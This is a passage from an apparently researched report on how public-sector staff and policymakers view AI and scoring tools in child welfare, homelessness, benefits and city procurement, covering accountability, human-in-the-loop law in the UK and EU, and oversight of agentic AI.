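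Part of the problem was missing context, as in Allegheny County. CANS covers the child's behaviour over the past 30 days. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to care for the child. The form had no place to record a predictable crisis, so staff raised the scores in advance. The therapist added that children often behave worse at first when therapy begins to reach the underlying trauma, and that anyone who only compares one form with the next will mistake this for failure.

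The payments led to even more editing. When a child improves, the needs score falls and the foster parents are paid less, so those who do the job well earn less. Good foster homes are scarce and another move can harm a child, so caseworkers exaggerated needs to keep a placement going. Some foster parents pressed caseworkers to match the payments they had received for a previous child. Staff also changed scores when the recommended kind of home had no vacancies. New caseworkers learned from older ones how to do this without attracting attention.

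Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra labour staff put in to make a tool's output usable for the family in front of them. The programme director rejected the word "gaming" because she saw CANS as policy like any other, which staff are there to interpret and, where necessary, bend. Lipsky described the same habit in offices without computers, where it also had drawbacks. In Wisconsin, inflated scores sent children to therapy they did not need and left the agency unable to rely on its own data about children's mental health. A model trained on those records would reflect foster care payment rates as well as information about the children.

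The same staff liked another scoring tool, 7ei, which the agency had built around its training on childhood trauma. A team discusses seven areas, such as the child's relationships and the support available to the carer, and scores each one. Supervisors follow the scores over time, and nobody uses them to predict an outcome. Fifteen of the 20 said that decisions at the agency start from 7ei. Their main complaint was that lawyers and courts, who did not know the family, could still block a plan. These workers seem to have objected less to scoring a child than to basing a decision on the score alone. Most of them thought of both tools as assessment forms, so the study is better evidence about scoring people than about machine learning.

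### Ranking people for scarce housing

The county that Kuo and colleagues studied has enough housing for fewer than half of its homeless residents. The county had been using its tool for more than two years when they did their research. They spoke to four county outreach workers, five people from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. To let participants without technical knowledge criticise the model, they drew each stage of its design as a comic strip and left one panel blank for the participant's own ideas.

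A county worker runs the tool by pressing a button. The tool takes the applicant's records from the county's data warehouse and predicts three things that could happen within 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency-room visits, at least one psychiatric inpatient stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and at least one jail booking. It uses these predictions to produce a score from 1 to 10, which determines the waiting list.

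Several participants doubted that these events measure harm to the person. One service provider noted that the events are costly to powerful institutions and may measure that cost better than they measure suffering. Another, who offers medical care on the street, worried more about people who eat from bins or sleep beside busy junctions to drown out the voices in their heads, and who never reach a psychiatric ward. A formerly homeless man said hospital staff searched him three times while he was in severe pain, until he left. Experiences like his keep people away from the services whose records the model uses.

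The county's workers can use a questionnaire instead of the score if the applicant has less than 90 days of records or if the score looks wrong. In rare cases, they can also request priority for someone. But one worker said of the questionnaire, "we're really not supposed to do that". The same worker was trying to find help for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and had scored three out of ten.

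Talking to applicants also has drawbacks, so officials who prefer a conversation to a database still have to specify what kind of conversation they mean. The county previously used a questionnaire for all applicants, and replaced it because it was slow, possibly inaccurate and liable to make them relive traumatic experiences. One question was whether they had exchanged sex for money. A formerly homeless participant who was accepted through the questionnaire attributed this to being a good test taker.

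Los Angeles uses a questionnaire of this type, and its policymakers are more willing to try AI. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who influence how the region allocates housing. The interviewees worked for service providers, non-profits and government agencies, so not all were public officials. They were responding to a proposal and had not used the tool.

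Under the existing method, clients answer 35 questions and receive a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. White clients have tended to score higher than others, and the questionnaire's designers never meant it for matching people to homes. Los Angeles now uses the score only to decide who is eligible. The policymakers had other criticisms, many of them about human discretion. They said that clients and case managers exaggerate answers, and that a client may be lucky or unlucky with a case worker. One interviewee said that staff have to comply when a politician phones about a particular person.

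The proposed system would put each client in a queue for one type of help. The researchers showed the policymakers modelled results in which about 300 more people, or 2 percent, left homelessness if staff always followed the recommendation. By the end of the interviews, all but one saw some benefit, but most wanted a person to stay involved, and they described the data as "horrible" and "messy". They also pointed out much the same gaps as frontline staff. The database might record a disability without showing whether the client has a prosthetic leg or schizophrenia, and a crowded shelter may be the wrong place for someone who has spent years in jail.

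The two groups may differ partly because of their jobs. A policymaker can weigh an average gain across the region against the faults of the current method, while an outreach worker has to tell someone in person that their score does not qualify them for anything.

### Job centres, a dashboard and a language model

There is less evidence from employment and benefits offices. In Denmark, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with 35 caseworkers from the public employment service and interviewed five job-placement specialists for *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*. They describe how caseworkers produce documentation together, so the file a model takes as input is itself the result of discussion and judgement. Kawakami and colleagues summarise a related series of workshops that Holten Møller and colleagues held with job-placement caseworkers, data scientists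 and developers. The data scientists concentrated on predicting who would be unemployed for a long time, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support.

In the 2026 doctoral thesis *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing studies the city of Rotterdam's work and income services in the Netherlands and argues that even the most sophisticated technology cannot replace human judgement, empathy and discretion. But the thesis's two chapters on frontline staff concern a data dashboard, which gathers and displays information and need not involve AI, so they are more relevant to how digital systems change officials' work than to whether a model can judge a case.

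Kersing also points out that people who apply for benefits used to meet an official at the start. Now they fill in a digital form, and much of the later contact is spent checking and correcting information. Officials who work this way may know little about an applicant beyond the record, whether or not a tool scores the case. Their claim to know more than the database therefore depends on whether their employer gives them time to meet applicants.

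The argument about missing context is also weaker for tools that read text, because case notes contain a lot of what databases leave out and a language model can go through thousands of them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on notes from a non-profit child welfare agency that serves a large Canadian city under provincial rules. The study included no staff interviews, although some of the co-authors work at the agency. It used 6,031 notes on 100 families, from cases between January 2022 and June 2025. The model classified each note by whether it showed work towards a goal in the family's service plan, and a researcher labelled the same notes by hand.

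In the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80 percent of the notes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random labelling in the same proportions would have produced agreement on about half of them. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the shortest cases this gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.40 for cases that lasted roughly eight months to a year and 0.47 for the longest cases. In the eight-month to one-year group, the model wrongly marked 47 percent of the irrelevant notes as relevant.

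The model was Llama 3.1 in a version small enough to run on an agency's own computers, which kept the notes private. A stronger model or better instructions would probably prevent some of the errors. The model did not recognise local abbreviations for hospitals, and it often could not tell which parent a note was about because the researchers had removed the names. Other difficulties had less to do with the model. In long cases, new problems made the plan out of date, as when a parent was under house arrest and could no longer visit the child. Sometimes even the people involved were unsure of the right answer. One plan called for the parents to work with a mediator, but they were in such conflict that the caseworker reluctantly mediated herself. The co-authors from the agency thought managers might not count this as work on the plan, although they could see the case for counting it. A better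 model cannot resolve this, because the agency first has to decide what it means by progress.

### Closing some decisions to AI, and the reply

A few officials think no improvement would be enough. One Allegheny screener said of the score, "I don't think it should have a role, period, honestly". The only Los Angeles policymaker who remained opposed throughout the interview thought computer matching would sever what ought to be a human connection. The British social workers who disliked every system that makes or steers decisions seem close to this position.

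The best argument for keeping AI out of a decision does not depend on accuracy. A risk score assesses a family by what happened to other families with similar records. A mother can hardly respond to a statistical resemblance the way she could to an allegation about a specific event. The decision to investigate also begins a relationship between the family and the agency, and the official who visits needs reasons she can explain and defend. This argument still allows many other uses of computers. For example, an outreach worker in Kuo and colleagues' study asked why the county's systems could not spare homeless people from having to tell the same story repeatedly.

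Critics reply that officials are inconsistent and biased too, so a ban on scores leaves each case to whichever official answers the call. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, showed 12 American parents and social workers pairs of cases and asked whether an algorithm should treat the two alike. In most scenarios, the participants showed little agreement. They had only a list of facts about each case, with no call or visit to go on, so the result does not show how consistently hotline staff decide. But it does suggest that people who care about fairness can disagree about what it requires for the same two families.

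Personal contact is not always humane either, and people also complain about how staff use their discretion. Kersing's thesis opens with a benefit recipient who told a Rotterdam council committee in December 2021 that municipal staff came into people's homes in groups of three and went through everything, including the laundry basket. A woman in Kuo and colleagues' study complained that medical staff had misdiagnosed her cancer because they assumed she wanted free opioids.

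Some Allegheny staff accept part of this reply. One screener said that a dirty house can provoke a moral judgement that has little to do with risk, and gave the score more weight in such cases. Another thought that decisions had become more consistent since the tool arrived. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners used the score when they were unsure. One of them also followed it more readily when in a hurry. They found scores in the middle of the range hard to interpret and generally ignored them, so the tool helped them little with many of the cases that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous.

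Most of the Los Angeles policymakers also hoped that AI would reduce human bias. Several feared that it would instead reproduce the racism in past records, and three of the Allegheny staff believed that their tool gave higher scores to poor families and ethnic minorities. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that Allegheny's workers reduced the disparities in the scores. The tool's overall effect on racial gaps is still disputed.

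Most officials who accept the reply would keep a person in charge and treat the score as a second opinion. One of the Los Angeles policymakers doubted that case managers would keep treating it that way. The policymaker said that they make these judgements quickly and under stress, and tend to follow guidelines because they assume they do not know the whole history, so they can come to treat a suggestion as a rule.

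## The view that staff will be blamed for the tool's errors

Whether an official follows a tool's score or overrides it, her name is on the decision. Some of Allegheny County's hotline staff followed scores they disagreed with, partly because they feared criticism. Other officials expect to be blamed when AI gets something wrong, so they avoid it or use it without telling anyone.

Suppose a benefits officer gets a tool that drafts decision letters. Each draft saves her ten minutes, which she uses for the next letter, so the council gets most of the benefit. One day a draft gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, she misses the error, and a resident loses money. She did not choose the tool, cannot see why it wrote what it did, and has not been told how thoroughly to check its drafts. She can explain her own mistakes, for instance by saying that she misread a date, but if the tool makes one,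 she can only say that she failed to notice it. She may well prefer to write the letters herself, even if that takes longer and she believes the tool makes fewer mistakes than she does.

Workers outside government describe a similar position. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The bank staff among them had to explain loan refusals to customers, although an automated system had made the decisions. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers still answer for outcomes after the power to decide them has moved to the AI system.

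### Four kinds of blame

Officials who say they would be "responsible" for an error may mean legal liability, discipline at work, professional duty or moral responsibility. Each has different consequences, and protection against one may be useless against another.

Legal liability means having to pay or put things right. UK data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, a resident harmed by a breach can seek compensation from the controller or from a company that processes data for it, and the regulator can fine the controller. The controller for the benefits officer's letter would normally be the council, so her fear of being sued personally over an honest mistake is probably the least justified of her fears, at least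 under this law.

An official's employer decides whether to discipline her, and it can do so even when no resident has been harmed. If she pastes someone's medical details into a personal ChatGPT account, her employer may warn or dismiss her even if the resulting letter is perfect. The likelihood depends on local rules, and is hard for her to predict if her employer has none.

Professional duty applies to staff whose occupation has its own regulator. Social workers in England have one, but benefits officers usually do not. A regulator can restrict or end a career, and changing employer does not remove that risk. Social workers who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they took full responsibility for AI-drafted notes were speaking mainly of their professional duty.

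Moral responsibility depends on what she knew and could control. If she had time to check the deadline and didn't bother, some blame is fair. If her manager allowed two minutes for a long letter, much of the blame belongs to the manager. The other kinds of blame depend less on these things. A council can be liable when no individual did anything wrong, and an employer can discipline someone who had no real chance of catching the error. A council's promise to pay damages also does not help a social worker who is worried about her registration.

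### Twenty-five officials in a Vietnamese province

The fullest interview evidence on this fear comes from Binh Duong, an industrial province in southern Vietnam. Nguyen Duy, Ruangthamsing and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Developing Countries*, interviewed 25 civil servants there in June 2025 about general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. They used snowball sampling, in which participants refer others, and required everyone to work in a provincial or departmental office and have at least two years' experience. The group included managers and ordinary staff from fields such as administration, IT, infrastructure, the environment, law, health and tax. The semi-structured interviews lasted 30 to 75 minutes. Few new themes appeared after about 20 interviews, and the researchers held five more to check.

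The researchers chose Binh Duong because it was unusually well prepared. It had invested heavily in digital services and won an international award for them in 2023. They reasoned that if officials met obstacles even there, officials in poorer provinces would probably meet the same ones or worse.

The questions and the analysis followed the Technology–Organization–Environment framework, which sorts the influences on an organisation's use of a new tool into features of the technology, the organisation's resources and outside conditions such as regulation. Using the framework ensures that interviewers cover all three, but also makes them likely to find something to report under each.

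The first finding was that staff had taken up generative AI informally and by choice. They used it mainly to draft and summarise documents, and many estimated that it cut their working time by 30 to 50 percent. Newer staff treated it as a mentor. Leaders encouraged experiments, and one interviewee said a leader's own use could count as "an unofficial acceptance". Officials expected a reform that abolished the district level of government to increase their workload.

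The study also found that the province had provided little to support this. Interviewees described general encouragement with no specific plan, no budget for subscriptions and only basic training. The tools were not connected to government systems. Some staff paid for their own accounts, and others used free versions with weaker data protection.

The researchers call their third finding an "AI accountability vacuum". It combines fear of leaking residents' data or state secrets, a lack of rules on which data and tasks are acceptable, and uncertainty about who is responsible for AI errors. Interviewees expected individual employees to be held responsible. One said, "If mistakes occur, employees will take all responsibility".

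The framework usually treats the outside environment as a set of pressures and rules, but Nguyen Duy and colleagues also count the absence of rules as an influence. This addition seems useful because an official who has no strict rule telling her what to avoid may learn what counts as misconduct only after she has done it.

The researchers call the reluctance of some staff "rational resistance". They argue that these officials are reluctant because they see that AI would add to their liability without improving their work much, while the old way of working is safe, and not because they fear technology. This resistance was reportedly most common among experienced staff, and several interviewees described officials over 45 as more hesitant. The argument explains the incentives convincingly, but the published quotations are weaker evidence of what older officials think. One comes from a staff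 member with two years' service, who said that older colleagues "feel their experience is enough", which sounds more like confidence in their own skills than a calculation about liability.

Nguyen Duy and colleagues write that other staff often used the tools without telling supervisors or colleagues. Here too, the quotations only partly support the claim. Staff mention having personal accounts, teaching themselves and being unsure of the rules, but nobody describes hiding a particular piece of work. The paper is also inconsistent about whether staff use AI for official documents. Staff name drafting these documents as a main benefit, but the researchers later conclude that staff avoid using AI for them. Both could be true if officials draft with AI and then submit the text as entirely their own.

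Still, officials have a clear incentive to conceal their use of AI. An official who admits using it gains little if the document is good. If the document contains an error, her admission shows that she relied on an unapproved tool, whereas the same error in a document she presents as her own looks like an ordinary slip. She also has a reason to keep using AI, because her leaders praise innovation. One interviewee thought that AI would not take people's jobs, but that those who did not use it would lose theirs. Using it quietly saves the official time and avoids awkward questions. However common such use is, it prevents her employer from learning from the errors or stopping residents' data from reaching an outside company.

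Staff protected themselves by checking the tool's output against official documents and their own knowledge, which used up some of the time they had saved. They had more confidence in specialised systems, such as one for courts, which suggests that their caution did not come from a general dislike of AI.

These findings apply less readily to other countries than the researchers suggest. Vietnam is a one-party state, and its civil servants work under strict rules with penalties for breaking them. They may have less room than officials elsewhere to challenge a superior, refuse an instruction or blame the institution in public. A British or American official who fears blame may have a union, a professional body or a local newspaper to turn to. The Vietnamese officials may also have been guarded in interviews, especially when a colleague had put the researchers in touch with them. The reform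 added unusual pressure, as Binh Duong merged into Ho Chi Minh City on 1 July 2025, within weeks of the interviews. Officials anywhere could be encouraged to use AI without being given rules for it, but how much they risk by using it depends heavily on the system they work in. The study also reports fears of punishment, but no cases in which an employer punished someone for an AI error.

### The human in the loop as somebody's job

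London councils often give one person the job of catching an AI tool's errors. In March 2025, *Humans in the Loop*, by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's councils, reported that they increasingly designate an officer as the human in the loop for a particular system. This officer, who usually works in the service concerned, reviews the output, then corrects it, approves it or uses it in a decision. In the United States, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, describes the same arrangement as quickly becoming the default safeguard in rules for public-sector AI.

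The officer is there to catch errors, but her presence may also keep the system from counting as fully automated in law. A council may therefore be tempted to name an officer whether or not she can do the checking. LOTI warns that councils may adopt riskier tools out of "a false sense of security", assuming that a person will stop any harm.

To do the job, the officer needs time to read the output before it takes effect, and targets that allow for it. She needs to know the subject well enough to spot a wrong answer, and the tool well enough to know where it tends to fail. She needs the authority to overrule it without asking permission or having to defend herself afterwards. She also needs the source, such as the recording behind a case note or the records behind a score, because without it she can judge only whether the output sounds plausible.

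Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, cite a similar list from earlier research, which also requires the reviewer to have the self-control to act on her own judgement and to share the aims of the oversight. They use the theory of what programs can compute to offer a test of whether a reviewer has any influence. They model the reviewer as a source that a program consults while it runs. A consultation is a "real query" only if her answer can change the set of possible results, leaving aside her power to stop the process.

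If a housing program proposes one applicant and the officer can only accept or halt, there are no real queries. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring. If the program offers five applicants and she picks one, there is one real query, at the end. If she and the program work through the case together, with each answer shaping the next step, there may be many.

More real queries give the officer more influence and make it easier to see how the result came about, but harder to say afterwards whether she or the program caused an error. With a simple accept button, blame is easy to assign, but it falls on the officer, who had the least influence over the result, and the faulty system can stay in use. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

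### What UK and EU law requires

Until 5 February 2026, UK law generally prohibited organisations from making decisions with significant effects on people by solely automated means, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced that rule with a more permissive one. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions do not apply retroactively.

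A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly serious one. Shoosmiths gives the allocation of welfare benefits or housing as an example. A council may make such a decision without a human reviewer, but it must tell the resident about it and let them comment, contest it and have a person intervene. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the council also needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. Many social care decisions would fall under this stricter rule because they depend on health information.

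The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail. It requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can add to the definition by regulation. Shoosmiths also refers to older European guidelines, which require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a recent Austrian case, the factors that counted against a finding of full automation included training advisers to make independent assessments, keeping records and discussing results with the people concerned. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

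These duties fall on the council, which Shoosmiths argues must also train its reviewers and assess their work. A council also cannot use its supplier as an excuse. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a police force whose facial recognition supplier would not release details needed to test the software for bias. The court ruled that commercial confidentiality did not relieve the force of its own equality duty.

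The rules on automated decisions do not cover much of what worries officials who draft with AI. A meeting summary is not normally a decision about anyone, so these rules do not specify how an officer should check it. General data protection duties, including accuracy, still apply, but they do not establish whether a two-minute check is enough.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018. Where it allows them because of a contract or consent, human intervention is one of the safeguards, as *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains. The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in public services and benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that reviewers can understand and monitor them, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override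 it and stop the system safely.

That requirement is not yet in force. Legislators postponed it in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly after the rules take effect (amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). But organisations using AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy (Data Protection Report, 2026).

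Even full compliance with the GDPR and the AI Act may not give a reviewer what she needs. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law adequately covers the quality of oversight or the overseer's place in the organisation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers many common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic.

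### When the tool takes several steps

All of this assumes a single output to review, but an AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal without approval at each. After a missed viewing, for example, an agent might read the applicant's emails, record a refusal, offer the flat to the next household, update the waiting list and send a letter. If the officer sees only the letter, she may find nothing wrong with it, even though the agent wrongly recorded the refusal and another family has already accepted the flat.

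Approving every step would take a staff member five hours a day if an agent took ten steps in each of 60 daily cases and each approval took 30 seconds. Checking only a few steps is risky because small error rates add up. If each step is right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, so nearly one case in five would contain a mistake.

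Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, examined whether public bodies are ready to oversee AI agents. They interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency, all recruited through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated. The interviews covered oversight of digital projects in general, so the conclusions about agents are largely the researchers' inference.

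The officials described oversight as a series of approvals. A project team consults the data protection or cybersecurity unit when it starts a project, uses a new kind of data or moves to a new stage. These units can veto a project, and some interviewees scaled back their plans before submitting them. Once a unit has approved a project, oversight largely stops. This can work for software that behaves consistently, but an agent's actions vary with each case, and a central unit cannot examine every action.

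Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight must move to the departments that use the agents, though some central control should remain. But their interviewees said staff outside digital units often had few digital skills and very high workloads, and saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden. The proposal could therefore worsen the fear of blame, because busy caseworkers would have to answer for a whole chain of actions. The researchers want monitoring screens that are designed with caseworkers and use their terms. Interviewees who had worked in teams of project staff and compliance experts reported better results, which is a reason not to leave caseworkers to supervise alone.

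A more limited approach is to require approval only before a step that is hard to undo. The UK government's AI Playbook, a voluntary guide for civil servants that Shoosmiths quotes, says a person should review generative AI output before it leads to actions such as sending emails or changing records. In the housing example, the officer would approve the refusal before the agent offered the flat to anyone else. She could still miss an error, but she would be reviewing the refusal while there was time to correct it.

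### Why residents need a named person

Those who want to keep individual responsibility argue that a resident who loses a place on a housing list needs a person who can explain why and put it right. If every official can blame the tool, the resident may go from the housing office to the IT department to the supplier without finding anyone who will reconsider the case. LOTI points out that people can be held accountable for mistakes in a way that a language model cannot. It adds that residents may prefer a human decision, even a worse or more expensive one.

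Responsibility can also make officials more careful. The Vietnamese civil servants checked AI text closely, at least partly because they expected to answer for it, and the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway wanted staff to copy notes across by hand for much the same reason. Officials have always signed letters based on other people's work, such as a doctor's report or a colleague's calculation, and on this view they are just as responsible for letters drafted with an AI tool.

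These are good reasons to keep a named person, but they do not justify blaming her for every error. She can explain a decision to a resident and reopen it without being punished or losing her job over it. A fair employer would discipline her for skipping a check she could have done, or for putting residents' data into a tool she knew was banned. It would treat an error that a reasonable check would have missed as a fault in the system and encourage staff to report it, which would also give them less reason to hide their use of AI tools.

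Nguyen Duy and colleagues similarly recommend interim guidance that separates low-risk uses, such as internal memos, from high-risk ones, such as handling citizens' data, followed by approved tools and shared checking procedures. In the longer term, they want the organisation to be collectively accountable. That would relieve individual staff, but responsibility shared by a whole department can easily end up belonging to nobody, and residents have reason to fear that.

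LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, published with the Shoosmiths guide in May 2026, sets a more demanding standard, that there must always be a human who can control the process, explain why things happened and respond directly to residents. An officer who can only accept or reject drafts may be able to respond to residents, but she does not control the process. To meet the standard, a council would also have to name the manager who decided how many drafts she must review and how long she has for each.

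## The view that local government lacks the expertise and leverage to use AI well

Many of the managers, IT staff and procurement officers in interview studies expect AI to be useful but doubt that their own council or city can choose a good tool, test it and get it fixed when it fails. They say that nobody in their organisation knows how often the tool gets things wrong, and that the supplier will not or cannot tell them. Without that information, a manager cannot set a sensible limit on how many drafts an officer reviews.

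People who hold this view point out that local governments buy most of their AI. A caseworker who distrusts a score can at least compare it with what she knows about the family, but a procurement officer has to judge a product before anyone in the city has used it, mostly on evidence from the company selling it. A bad choice can affect every case the tool handles, and the contract may run for years.

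### What city managers said in 2020

For *Artificial intelligence in local governments*, Yigitcanlar, Agdas and Degirmenci (2022) interviewed 14 city managers by video between August and October 2020. The article appeared in a journal issue in 2023, but the interviews took place two years before ChatGPT was released. Eleven of the managers worked for six city councils in Queensland, Australia, and three for the American cities of Pearland, Texas, and Raleigh, North Carolina. The study counted heads of IT, smart-city directors and a budget manager as city managers. The researchers invited 132 people and required experience with AI, so the few who accepted were mostly enthusiasts.

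The uses they described concerned roads and buildings more than individual residents. In Moreton Bay, a camera on a garbage truck filmed the road while software scanned for potholes and cracks. The same council used drones and machine learning to find faults on the roofs of more than 1,700 buildings. The Sunshine Coast had a robot lawnmower at its stadium, and Brisbane analysed residents' calls, letters and complaints to see which services people were unhappy with.

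None of the managers thought their council was ready to use AI across all its work. They cited biased training data, cost, a lack of regulation, limited staff knowledge and the difficulty of checking automated decisions. Some expected older residents to resist AI. A Sunshine Coast manager had retired a robot because its software was out of date and it did not do what the council had expected. Several thought AI would widen the gap between councils that could afford it and those that could not.

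The worry about price is now the most dated. By 2024 an American city had run a generative AI pilot for $5. Yigitcanlar and colleagues also do not list suppliers who refuse to answer questions as a constraint, though this became a main complaint in later studies. The omission may be partly because their question about preparedness gave know-how, technology, finance, regulation and ethics as examples, but not suppliers.

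### Following a purchase

The most detailed account of how cities buy AI is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Eleven worked in IT, five in innovation teams, two in management and budget offices and one in human resources. Their posts included chief information officer, privacy specialist, vendor manager and director of procurement. All seven cities already used AI acquired from outside, such as licence plate readers, translation services and chatbots, and five could not develop their own.

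The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and ten of the 19 interviewees worked in places with more than 500,000 residents. Even a city the study called small could have almost 200,000. The cities in the study are therefore probably better equipped than most.

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about public housing. In a full purchase, staff write a request for proposals, which explains what the city needs and what information bidders must provide. A group of employees then scores the companies' proposals. Liz (a pseudonym), a procurement specialist, showed the researchers an earlier IT purchase with ten evaluators. Each evaluator gave every bidder between 1 and 15 points on each criterion, such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators then met to compare scores and choose three companies to give live demonstrations.

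Next, the city and the winning company negotiate a contract that sets the price and term, and may also settle who owns the data and who pays if a resident sues over bias. Both sides often start from templates written by their own lawyers. One city that could not reach its supplier discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Some city councils have to approve every contract, which gives the public a chance to object, but others do not vote on contracts at all.

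A city usually has to sign a contract before it can use a paywalled system. When problems appeared, some employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, but cities seldom renegotiated. The review criteria were also designed for ordinary software. IT staff asked whether a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. Those criteria suit a payroll program, but they do not test whether a chatbot will give a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal. In one chatbot purchase, the city's team and the supplier never discussed the risk of made-up answers.

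The questions staff asked also depended on rules the city had made for other reasons. Cities with privacy programmes had their privacy staff work on AI, and one of these specialists asked suppliers where their training data came from and whether people had consented. In cities without privacy or surveillance policies, employees spoke much more favourably about AI for policing and "smart city" projects.

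### How AI avoids review

This scrutiny applies only if the city makes a full purchase, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities in other ways. They base this judgement on interviews and documents, not a count of purchases, but the interviewees gave many examples.

The simplest way for city employees to avoid a competition is to buy something cheap, because city rules let them spend up to a certain amount on a government card without one. Olivia, a director of procurement, explained that these thresholds use price as the measure of a project's risk. Price is a poor guide to the harm an AI tool can do, though it is a reasonable measure for office furniture, and a free tool may never come to the procurement office's attention. Adrian, an IT director, works in a city where his department had few ways to see what other departments bought below the threshold. An employee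 there had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the company behind it.

Gifts can have the same effect. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, donated its predictive policing technology to New Orleans. Cities can also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has already negotiated. This saves months of work, but the city often accepts the existing terms without adding its own clauses on AI.

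AI is hardest to catch when it arrives in software the city already owns. A supplier can add an AI feature in an update, which triggers no review because the city isn't buying anything. Pitt Cyber's *Procuring Public Sector AI*, a guide for local governments that grew out of the same research, gives Microsoft Copilot as an example. Several interviewees had struggled to switch off new AI functions in software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but few cities could do the same with their email and document software. Larger governments face this problem too. The GAO (2026), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, describes both agency-directed and "vendor-driven" acquisition of AI in federal agencies.

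The housing department could therefore get its chatbot without a request for proposals. An employee could pay for a subscription by card, or the supplier of the department's tenancy software could add a chatbot in its next update. Either way, the IT department might learn about it from a tenant's complaint. One interviewee believed their city had never bought anything involving AI, but colleagues there said it had.

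Three of the seven cities responded by setting up a separate AI review. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a ticket, and IT specialists assess the risks whatever the tool costs. Hana's city built the review into its existing online purchasing system, so she was fairly confident of catching new tools. Mari's city also sends donated tools through its central review. These reviews seem to be the best way to handle cheap and donated tools. They work less well for AI features added to existing software, where the city may have to rely on someone noticing the change.

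### Asking suppliers for evidence

A review achieves little if staff do not know what to ask. One procurement specialist told the researchers, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI", and so felt that she was failing at her job. Suppliers did not volunteer basic facts, and many officials learned most of what they knew about a product from its supplier's sales demonstrations.

Staff who knew what to ask often could not interpret the answer. Jennifer, who manages a privacy programme, wondered how her department could tell whether a reported R-squared (the share of variation in an outcome that a model accounts for) was good. She wanted someone to tell cities which error rates were acceptable. Existing guides deliberately leave that decision to each city, because cities differ in how much risk they will accept.

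An overall accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a supplier tests its housing chatbot on 90 questions about opening hours and 10 about eviction. If the chatbot gets all the opening-hours questions right and all the eviction questions wrong, it is 90 percent accurate. A city that sees only the overall figure would not know that the chatbot fails the tenants with the most to lose. To find out, the city needs the test questions, or at least the results for each type.

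Suppliers often refused to provide this kind of detail. They cited intellectual property when cities asked about copyrighted material in the training data, accuracy for different demographic groups, or whether the company would train its models on city data. One exception was a company that was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of conditions where they were inaccurate.

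When a supplier refused to share information, a city's response depended partly on whether its reviewers had the authority to block the purchase. Rebecca's city had made AI review a required approval step, and she cancelled a purchase after the supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards. Cities can therefore create some of the leverage they lack by requiring approval from AI reviewers.

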